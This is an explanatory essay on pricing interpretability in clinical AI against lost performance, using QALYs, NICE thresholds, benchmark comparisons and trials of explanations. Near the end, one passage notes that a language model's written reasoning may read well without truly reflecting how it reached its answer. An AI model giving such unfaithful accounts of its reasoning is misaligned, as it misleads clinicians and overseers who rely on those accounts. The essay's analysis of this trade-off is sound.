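# Pricing Explicability and Other Non-Outcome Values in Decisions to Deploy AI

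## The choice between an opaque model and an explainable one

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate, from scans, blood tests and medical records, who is likely to have a disease. Some of these systems are interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, such as a short scoring rule that adds up points for age, blood pressure and a test result. Others are opaque models, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. The performance gap is the difference in results between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model for the same task. Researchers disagree about how often there is a gap, but where there is one, whoever deploys the system must decide how much performance to give up for an explanation.

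Health services already face similar choices. Asking for consent takes time that staff could spend on treatment, and single rooms cost more than wards. Consent, dignity and being given reasons are non-outcome values, which concern how a person is treated, apart from any effect on that person's health. A patient may want to know the reasons for a test result even when they won't change the treatment. Weighing the value of giving reasons against health gains is difficult mainly because only health gains have an accepted unit and a rough official price.

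Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), evaluate whether a health system should pay for a drug, device or programme. Regulators, such as the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decide whether a product may go on sale and on what conditions. Hospitals then choose among the products on sale. Under national guidance of June 2026, they should give more weight to patient outcomes and long-term value than to upfront cost, according to Public Finance's *NHS to shift from costs to outcomes under medtech procurement guidance* (2026).

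### A screening example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100,000 people attend screening for a disease, and 1,000 of them have it. Doctors find 300 of these cases under usual care, 800 with an interpretable model and 850 with an opaque one. The two models cost the same and raise the same number of false alarms. Each case found beyond the 300 gains an average of 0.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent.

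| Per year, 100,000 people screened | Usual care | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease whom doctors find | 300 | 800 | 850 |
| People with the disease whom doctors miss | 700 | 200 | 150 |
| Extra detections compared with usual care | – | 500 | 550 |
| QALYs gained compared with usual care | – | 400 | 440 |

The performance gap is 40 QALYs a year, or 0.0004 QALYs per person screened, which is about 3.5 hours of full health. At £30,000 per QALY, which is within the ranges that NICE uses, the gap is worth £1.2 million a year, or £12 per person.

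In the example, using the interpretable model instead of the opaque one loses forty years of healthy life across 100,000 people, an average of three and a half hours each. The same loss sounds much larger as a total than as an average. It falls on the fifty additional people whose disease goes undetected, who lose on average the equivalent of nine and a half months in full health. The other 99,950 lose nothing. Nobody can say beforehand who the fifty will be, so the average is a reasonable description of what is at stake for each person invited. The interpretable model also keeps ten elevenths of what the opaque model gains over usual care, so a programme that now has neither should worry more about staying with usual care than about which model it picks.

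The example assumes that doctors act on both models' alerts equally often, but they might not. If they dismissed one in seventeen of the opaque model's correct alerts because they could not check them, the fifty extra detections would disappear. That would be a reason to choose the interpretable model on health grounds alone, and an ordinary QALY count would include the loss. It is harder to determine what the explanation is worth after the analyst has counted every effect of this kind.

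### What explicability covers

Explicability, a term from AI ethics, is the demand that an AI system's workings be intelligible and that someone be accountable for how it works and for its results. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, compared published sets of principles for AI and found that most of their content fitted four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. It added explicability as a fifth.

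Explicability has two parts, intelligibility and accountability, and a hospital can have either without the other. It could deploy the opaque screening model and name a consultant who answers for every result, or use a ten-line scoring rule that everyone understands but nobody is responsible for when it goes wrong. Giving up 40 QALYs for the interpretable model gains intelligibility, but the hospital has to arrange accountability separately whichever model it chooses.

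People often use the same words for different forms of intelligibility. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2025) treats transparency as broader than interpretability and distinguishes models that are transparent by design, after-the-fact explanations of black-box models, and published details about how developers built and tested a model.

Their examples of transparent models are logistic regression, decision trees and scoring models. The RiskSLIM software, for instance, builds scores from a small set of predictors with whole-number weights. Suppose a screening score of this type refers anyone with five points or more. A woman with seven can see from the calculation itself that three points came from a blood marker, two from her age and two from her family history, and that without the blood marker she would have had four and no referral.

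A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. One common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), splits a single prediction into contributions from each input. If the model puts the average person's risk at 1% and this woman's at 9%, SHAP might attribute five of the eight percentage points to the blood marker, two to age and one to family history. For images, a method called Grad-CAM highlights the regions that were more relevant to the prediction. SHAP's breakdown looks much like the scoring rule's, but Ning and colleagues describe SHAP and similar tools as approximating the model's predictions and giving "some insights". The model did not reach 9% by adding up these three contributions, and the breakdown can mislead people about how it did reach that figure.

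Disclosure means publishing facts about a model as a whole, such as its training data and test results. One reporting standard, TRIPOD+AI, covers how developers selected their sample, chose predictors, built the model and assessed its performance. A hospital can use these facts to judge whether the model is likely to fail on its own patients, but they don't explain why the model gave the woman in the example a 9% risk.

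Disclosure and post hoc explanation both leave the opaque model in place, so doctors still find 850 people, and the cost is staff time, software and whatever the manufacturer loses by publishing. Only replacing the opaque model with the interpretable one loses 40 QALYs. The interpretable model should therefore be compared with an opaque model that already comes with disclosure, a post hoc explanation and a named person who answers for it. The £12 per person is the price of whatever the interpretable model offers beyond that package, which may be much less than the whole of explicability.

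Guidance on clinical AI often calls for explainability without supplying the figures needed to weigh it against performance. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on such systems. Of these, 70% addressed transparency and explainability, while 15.9% provided clinical indicators such as predictive values (how often a positive or negative result is right) or calibration (whether predicted risks match actual ones). The second figure is low partly because most of the frameworks were meant for research, not purchasing. Still, a hospital that relied on them would find more about the need for an explanation than about how to measure what it gives up to get one.

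### QALYs, opportunity cost and the threshold

To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the years a person lives by a weight for their quality of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Four years at a weight of 0.75 make three QALYs, and so do three years in full health. The weights come from health questionnaires and from surveys of how bad the public judges different health states to be. The questionnaire NICE prefers, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In 2026 NICE moved to the EQ-5D-5L, a version with five levels of answer for each of these. Writing for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending it.

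The form has no question about whether the patient understood a decision or received reasons for it. An explanation adds QALYs only if it changes one of the five answers, for example by making someone less anxious, or if it leads to better treatment.

NICE (2025), in the manual for its HealthTech programme, which evaluates devices, diagnostics and digital technologies including AI, notes that most outcomes of testing arise because doctors start, change or stop treatment. Few trials follow patients from the test to the final outcome, so analysts link separate studies of how accurate the test is, what doctors do with the result, and what the treatment achieves. The 0.8 QALYs per detection in the screening example represents the result of linking such studies. In a real evaluation it would probably be the most uncertain number, and the value of the performance gap would be proportional to it.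 At 0.4 QALYs per detection, the gap would be 20 QALYs, or £6 per person.

The cost per QALY, or incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it yields compared with the alternative. Suppose that either screening model costs £8 million a year more than usual care. The interpretable model then costs £20,000 per QALY (£8 million divided by 400) and the opaque one about £18,200 (£8 million divided by 440). The opaque model gains 40 more QALYs for the same money, so on cost-effectiveness alone it is preferable to the interpretable model at any threshold.

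A health service with a fixed budget must take the £8 million from something else. The opportunity cost is the health, or other good, that someone else loses when resources or performance are given up. If the threshold is £30,000 per QALY, meaning that the National Health Service (NHS) could have gained one QALY for every £30,000 it spent elsewhere, then the £8 million displaces about 267 QALYs. The net gain in the population's health, which NICE calls the net health benefit, is then about 133 QALYs with the interpretable model and 173 with the opaque one. The difference between the models is 40 QALYs at any threshold because they cost the same.

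The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. In principle it should equal the opportunity cost. NICE (2022) accepts this principle in its manual for technology appraisals, but says it lacks complete information about the costs and QALYs of all competing programmes, so it uses a range and allows for judgement within it. For technology appraisals that range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The manual has included the new range since March 2026, and it also applies to appraisals that were already under way then.

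The government made this change without basing it on new economic evidence about what NHS money buys. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), DHSC, the UK's health department, called the threshold "a matter of public policy" and gave ministers the power to set it. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered its consultation, many objected to political interference, and some said the change could cause a net loss of health. For example, if care elsewhere in the NHS yields a QALY for £25,000 and NICE approves a drug at £35,000 per QALY, unidentified patients lose 1.4 QALYs for each one the drug adds.

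Whether the new range covers an AI device depends on its route through NICE. The higher range applies to medicines and to any health technology that goes through a technology appraisal. The manual for the HealthTech programme keeps the range at £20,000 to £30,000 for devices, diagnostics and AI tools. In a Q&A on the change, NICE said it was waiting for the government to decide whether to extend the increase, and it was still waiting in mid-2026. NICE can therefore apply different ranges to similar products that offer the same health gain. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) scopes AI that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer as a technology appraisal. NICE put CaRi-Heart, an AI tool that predicts heart attack risk, through the HealthTech programme and recommended it in December 2026, according to ICT&health's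 *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026).

For the performance gap in the screening example, the choice of route makes a modest difference:

| Price per QALY | Where NICE uses it | Value of 40 QALYs | Per person screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Lower end, HealthTech programme | £0.8 million | £8 |
| £25,000 | Lower end, technology appraisals | £1.0 million | £10 |
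| £30,000 | Upper end, HealthTech programme | £1.2 million | £12 |
| £35,000 | Upper end, technology appraisals | £1.4 million | £14 |

A new screening programme for people without symptoms would also have to pass the UK National Screening Committee, which considers other criteria besides cost-effectiveness, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prostate Cancer* (2026).

NICE has a rule for technologies that provide less benefit at a lower cost, whether or not they are explainable. Committees apply the usual range in reverse, to the money the health service saves for each QALY it loses. If the interpretable model were £1.5 million a year cheaper than the opaque one, the saving would be £37,500 per QALY lost, above the top of either range, and a committee could reasonably prefer the interpretable model on cost grounds. A saving of £600,000, or £15,000 per QALY lost, would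 be too small. If the two models cost the same, the case for the interpretable one has to rest on what NICE lists as "uncaptured benefits and non-health factors", which its committees may weigh but for which the manual sets no price.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-effectiveness analysis measures health in its own unit, so analysts need an outside threshold to decide when a gain is worth paying for. Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money, including health, time, privacy and, in principle, being given reasons. The analyst subtracts total costs from total benefits and prefers the option with the largest difference. Government departments and regulators use cost-benefit analysis because their rules affect things that have no common natural unit. A transparency rule for AI might take up manufacturers' engineering time, spare some patients a wrong diagnosis and give others reasons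 that they value for their own sake. A calculation in QALYs would include only some of these effects.

The money values usually represent what the affected people would be willing to pay, whereas NICE's threshold is meant to reflect what a fixed NHS budget could buy elsewhere, so the two can differ. Suppose a regulator values a QALY at £60,000, again an invented figure. The performance gap is then worth £2.4 million a year, or £24 per person screened, twice as much as at NICE's £30,000. But the regulator can also count the explanation as a separate benefit of the interpretable model, which NICE's calculation does not do. If people would pay £30 on average for a model whose reasoning they can follow, the interpretable model comes out ahead by £6 per person, or £600,000 a year.

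The two methods can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, given the same difference of 50 missed patients. The result depends on the £30, which is hard to estimate. People rarely buy explanations separately, so there is no market price, and survey answers depend on how the question describes the explanation and the missed disease that would come with it. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so unless the analyst corrects for that, a wealthy patient's wish for reasons counts more than a poor patient's, whereas a QALY counts the same for both.

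## How much performance an interpretable model gives up

All of these calculations start from the performance gap. The gap is an assumption in the screening example, but a real programme has to measure it. Developers set aside some records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and use the rest to fit the best opaque model and the best interpretable model they can. They then test both models on the records they set aside, because a model can partly memorise the cases it learned from and do better on them than it would on new patients. Testing both on the same records also means that neither gets an easier set of patients.

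Developers often summarise the results as an AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one person with the disease and one without it are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to the person with the disease. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always ranks the pair correctly scores 1. The AUC covers every possible cut-off for referral, which is convenient for comparing models. But a programme uses one cut-off, and what matters to patients is how many of them it wrongly refers or misses.

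### From AUC to patients

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared opaque and interpretable models while testing explanation methods. Eight of their public datasets had yes-or-no outcomes, on subjects such as diabetes, heart disease, spam email and wine quality. They split each dataset 20 times into three-quarters for fitting and one quarter for testing, and tuned four types of opaque model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The opaque models averaged an AUC of 0.917. An additive model, which has one curve for each input and adds up the values, reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883.

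To see what a gap as small as 0.017 could mean for patients, suppose a programme accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy people, and each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for sick and for healthy people.

| Model | AUC | Cases found per 1,000 people with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.883 | 656 |
| Additive | 0.900 | 702 |
| Opaque (average of four types) | 0.917 | 751 |

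On these assumptions, the additive model misses 49 more people per thousand than the opaque ones, almost the same loss as in the screening example. The difference stays between 49 and 58 for any false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. But real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, and a difference in AUC can come entirely from cut-offs that no programme would use. A hospital should therefore ask how many cases each model finds at the hospital's own cut-off.

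The gap in this study may also be an underestimate, because Selbæk and Hammer averaged the results of four types of opaque model instead of picking the best one for each dataset, as a developer would.

They attribute the rest of the gap to interactions, which an additive model can't represent. For example, if a blood marker indicates danger only in smokers, no single curve for the marker will capture that. They also tested how much of these interactions a post hoc explanation conveys, by adding up the contributions that SHAP assigns to each input and using the total as a prediction. Its AUC was 0.895, slightly below the additive model's. So a hospital that keeps the opaque model and provides SHAP breakdowns gets the extra accuracy, but the breakdowns leave out most of what produces it.

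### The price of interpretability

There are many interpretable models for any task, some much simpler than others, and the gap depends on how simple the model has to be. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, gave this trade-off a formal definition. Each model m has a cost c(m), which is its prediction error, and an interpretability loss L(m), which is higher for models that are harder to follow. For a chosen limit ℓ, the developer solves:

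minimise c(m), subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

Repeating this for every value of ℓ gives a curve of the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability. The price of interpretability is the extra error from choosing a simpler model on this curve.

Bertsimas and colleagues measure L by imagining someone explaining the model in steps, such as one coefficient at a time for a linear model or one split at a time for a decision tree. The simplest measure is the number of steps. In their toy example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. Its mean squared error is 2.04 with no inputs, 0.42 with height alone, and 0.25 with both. Leaving out weight raises the error by 0.17.

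Counting a model's steps doesn't measure whether they make sense. In the best two-input model, weight has a negative coefficient, because a heavy child of a given height tends to be younger. An explanation that starts with weight therefore begins by claiming that heavier children are younger, and the error at that step is 4.74, worse than using no inputs. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also define a loss that adds up the errors at every step, each multiplied by a factor the user chooses. If the user insists on the best possible first step, the best two-step model has an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25. How much accuracy an easy-to-follow model gives up thus depends on what counts as easy to follow, and someone has to decide that before measuring anything.

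Some training methods explicitly set how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. Cynthia Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes a method that minimises the share of cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size. If λ is 0.01, the method accepts up to one percentage point more errors to remove one rule. Across 100,000 people, that is up to 1,000 extra wrong classifications per rule. The developer who sets λ makes this trade-off, perhaps without the hospital knowing.

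### Rudin's case that there is often no gap

Rudin argues that developers usually lose no performance by choosing an interpretable model, and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a "myth". On structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure), neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, once the data is well prepared.

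One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether the police will arrest someone again. A machine-learned list of three rules does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

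COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it leaves open whether a complex model could beat the three rules. For evidence that it couldn't, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning predicted reoffending about as accurately as interpretable methods, and on her long experience in healthcare, energy and finance, where she hasn't met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

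Rudin also argues that a test on a fixed dataset undervalues interpretable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

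Rudin derives two possible rules from this. The stricter one would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, restates the stricter rule so that the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model has "a similar accuracy". It predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

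That prediction depends heavily on what "similar" means. If the two models are equally accurate, nobody has to weigh accuracy against interpretability. But if their AUCs are 0.900 and 0.917, a regulator has to decide whether they are similar enough when one misses about fifty more cases per thousand, and the strict rule doesn't help with that decision. The milder rule seems more useful here because it would at least make the size of the gap public.

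### Recent comparisons on tables

Some recent comparisons support Rudin. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares models on public datasets where the task is to predict a quantity. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs, had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular opaque model that combines many decision trees. Average ranks show which model tends to win, but not by how much. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network with a more interpretable design that matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly short on four.

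*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much performance they give up relative to uninterpretable models. The "interpretability tax" it reports is extra training time. For one type of compact decision tree, the increase was about a hundredfold, but the benchmark capped each final training run at five minutes, so the extra time matters far less than a missed diagnosis.

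Their results are still useful for choosing which interpretable method to include in a comparison. EBMs did best overall. For yes-or-no predictions, which screening needs, the other methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which method would do best. A developer who gets poor results from one interpretable method has therefore learned little about how well the best one would do. Billa and colleagues also found that an earlier study had ranked a rival method above EBMs after switching off the EBMs' pair terms. They warn that researchers who introduce a new method can unintentionally bias comparisons in its favour.

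A weak opaque model distorts the result in the other direction. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, included TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that takes a table of labelled examples as its input and predicts new rows without any further training. Their average accuracies on four collections of datasets were:

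| Collection (number of datasets) | TabICLv2 (opaque) | XGBoost (opaque) | EBM (interpretable) | TICL³ (partly interpretable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.4% | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The EBM beats XGBoost on two collections, almost matches it on another and is 1.5 points behind on TALENT. These results fit Rudin's view. But the EBM trails TabICLv2 on every collection, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Rudin's claim probably held for the opaque models of 2018, but it looks weaker for those of 2026. However, Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 rows of training data per dataset. A national screening programme would have far more, so the gap there could be quite different.

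Their own method, TICL³, trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. For each new case, it fits a simple linear formula that makes the prediction, so a person can check the arithmetic. But the opaque model selects the past cases used to fit the formula and supplies the target values. A patient could see how the formula reached 9%, but not why she got that formula.

The EBM's interpretability is also open to doubt. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in such models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against medical knowledge. Koike's replacement, which restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like shape, performs as well as additive models without pair terms and nearly as well as those with them. A hospital that wants a model its staff can follow may have to accept lower accuracy than the EBM column above shows. The loss would probably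 be largest where many inputs act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worst in those cases.

### Kidney allocation

These averages combine datasets on subjects as different as heart disease and wine, so they are a poor guide to any one decision. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for a single medical decision in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney from a dead donor offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, largely because they were hard to place in that order and deteriorated in the meantime. The organisation can jump ahead in the list to place a kidney faster, but this passes over people who were due an earlier offer.

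Pollack and colleagues built models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and flagged it for faster placement if the probability was below two-thirds. Their interpretable system combines a decision tree with 80 if-then rules taken from a random forest. It decides a case only when the statistical uncertainty is too small to change the recommendation, and otherwise defers. They compared it with XGBoost on 21,574 kidneys that neither had seen:

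| | XGBoost | Interpretable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Hard-to-place kidneys left in the normal order | 22.3% | 25.2% |
| Easy-to-place kidneys flagged needlessly | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| Average cost per decision | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| Flagged, of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that went unused | 2,079 | 1,920 |

The rules lose just over one point of accuracy, but they miss 159 more kidneys that might have been transplanted. Flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee a transplant, so at most 159 patients are affected. These figures slightly overstate the rules' performance, because the system deferred on 6.5% of kidneys and Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost's decisions for those.

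The average cost is 9.1% higher for the rules, counting 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for passing over people needlessly. The 0.5 puts a number on a non-outcome value, the fairness of the queue. The researchers chose it, although the method lets users change it. They write "We believe this cost is worth paying" because people can inspect what the system has learned, but they don't put a number on that benefit or estimate what it is worth in kidneys.

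About two-thirds of the extra cost comes from the 14% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rules are confident. The cost for these kidneys is 20% to 28% higher than XGBoost's, and in the worst group accuracy is 56.5% against XGBoost's 65.8%. For another 79% of kidneys, the tree and the rules reach the same confident answer, and the average cost is only 4.8% higher than XGBoost's. A hybrid system could use the readable rules for that 79% and XGBoost for everything else. About four in five decisions would still come from a rule that someone can check, and the extra cost would fall from 9% to roughly 3%.

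In screening, the difficult cases might belong to a particular group, such as an ethnic minority or women with dense breast tissue. An average loss of five points in detection could be a loss of fifty points in a group with a tenth of the cases and no loss for anyone else. One AUC for the whole population would hardly show this difference. Developers should report the loss for each group, even though estimates for small groups are uncertain.

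### From the test set to the clinic

Pollack and colleagues scored both systems against past decisions, which they say "should not be treated as ground truth", so a model scores better if it copies outdated habits more closely. They had an AI agent compare the interpretable system's 113 rules with the medical literature. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight involved kidneys with acute injury, which organisations have found hard to place, although recent studies suggest that some work well after a transplant. Doctors still need to check this audit, but if it is right, some of XGBoost's advantage may come from predicting refusals that should not have happened.

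Errors in the data can also shrink the performance gap. Rudin points out that if staff make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one. The chance of at least one error is 73% for a form with 130 independent entries, compared with 5% for a score with five inputs. This difference does not show up when the test data are clean. Other faults can go unnoticed when the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a model can do well in testing and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the fault, although in this case the researchers did find it in an opaque one.

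Tests on stored records also leave out the doctors, who may respond differently to a model they can check. Before choosing, a hospital could run both models on new patients for a few months without letting either affect care. This trial would reveal data errors and differences in equipment, but not how doctors respond to the alerts.

### Images, text and language models

All of these measurements concern tables. Scans and written notes consist of pixels or words, and a list of rules about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, that which approaches to interpretability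 are feasible depends heavily on the field of use and the kind of data.

If no interpretable model can do the task, the alternative to the opaque model is usual care, and insisting on interpretability means losing the whole benefit of the AI. In the screening example, the loss would be 440 QALYs a year instead of 40. A hospital might reduce the loss by having radiologists measure features such as the size of a lump and feeding these into a simple score, but that takes staff time, and the score can use only what the radiologists measure.

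Post hoc explanations are also less informative for images. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Large language models, which generate text, have no interpretable rival either, so the performance given up has to be measured differently. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer could avoid training methods that improve the answers but make the reasoning harder to read. The performance given up would then be the difference in test results between this model and one trained without the restriction. The benchmarks on tabular data don't show how large that difference would be. The reasoning could also be readable without accurately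 describing how the model reached its answer, in which case the developer would have given up performance for very little. Ramachandram and colleagues also mention looking at a model's attention, meaning the weights it gives to different parts of a sentence. This is a post hoc explanation, so it doesn't reduce performance, but it has the same weaknesses as other post hoc explanations.

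## What an explanation is worth to a patient

The performance gap is what a patient loses with an interpretable model, but she can gain from the explanation in two ways. If it shows that the model relied on a mistyped blood test, her doctor can correct the result, which may improve her health. She may also want to know the reasons for a decision about her own body even when knowing them will change nothing. Philosophers call an explanation's usefulness for getting something else, such as better health, its instrumental value. Any value it has beyond its effect on results is non-instrumental.

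Many of the usual reasons for wanting transparent medical AI are instrumental. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that a hospital can check whether an opaque model is reliable and fair by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. Such tests can't settle worries about accountability, legitimacy or patients' autonomy, although other philosophers dispute whether opaque models threaten these.

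The two kinds of value often come from the same explanation. Under the scoring rule described earlier, which refers anyone with five points, a woman has three points from a blood marker and isn't referred. She notices that the breakdown shows no points for family history, although her mother had the disease. Adding the two missing points brings her to five, so she is referred. If she has the disease, the explanation has improved her health, and a trial that followed patients would record the gain. If she doesn't, her health is the same, but she was able to check the decision and get it changed, which a QALY count would leave out.

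### Counting the same benefit twice

In the screening example, doctors act on both models' alerts equally often. Suppose a trial shows instead that doctors dismiss one in 34 of the opaque model's correct alerts because they can't check them. Doctors using the opaque model then find 825 people instead of 850, and the gap between the models falls from 50 people to 25. The remaining gap is 20 QALYs a year, worth £600,000 at £30,000 per QALY.

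Being able to check the interpretable model's alerts has therefore already earned it £600,000. If a committee now credits it with another £600,000 because explanations help doctors to trust the right alerts, the two models look equally good, although the interpretable one still misses 25 more people. The opposite mistake is to compare the models only on stored records, where no doctor is involved, and then refuse any credit for how doctors respond. What an analyst can fairly add depends on how researchers measured the gap:

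| How researchers measured the gap | Effects of the explanation that the figures include | What the analyst can still add |
|---|---|---|
| Both models on stored records | None | Effects on doctors and patients, and non-instrumental value |
| Doctors diagnosing with each model | Caught errors and misplaced trust | Effects on later treatment, and non-instrumental value |
| Patients followed to their final outcomes | All effects on those patients' health | Non-instrumental value |

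Surveys can also cause double counting. In the earlier cost-benefit example, people would pay £30 on average for a model they can follow, and the regulator valued the performance gap at £24 per person. If £10 of the £30 reflects a belief that such a model makes fewer mistakes, only £20 is left for the explanation itself, and the opaque model has the greater net benefit.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

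For several years the standard reference was a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. A standard model's predictions added 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps explaining them. Deliberately biased models cut accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps therefore did little to help clinicians notice a biased model, which is one of the main benefits that supporters claim for explanations.

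Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested such explanations on 623 lay people, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

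When the AI was right, its prediction raised accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 without one, a difference of 4.8 points. When the AI was wrong, its prediction lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 without it, a difference of 6.5 points. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the explanation raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. If people reacted in the same way to a worse AI, this average gain would disappear once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

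These people seem to have used the text mainly as a reason to agree with the AI. They averaged 75.8% with its help, but would have scored 83% by copying it every time. They also trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. Most of the improvement was in recognising harmless moles, which would matter less to a screening programme than finding cancers.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Written explanations helped them least of all the formats, although the difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but the doctors had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Medical students relied on the AI more than the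 doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects people.

The written explanations did help doctors judge how sure to be of their diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could lead to better decisions about whom to refer, but the experiment ended at the diagnosis.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, and that written explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first would take a little time but would not reduce the model's performance.

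The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them spot the model's mistakes.

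Their own figures support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, about 31% with the plain diagnosis and 80% with the list of five. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which could account for some of the gain. When every version of its advice was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for how often the model was right still found a benefit from the reasoning, so the question remains open.

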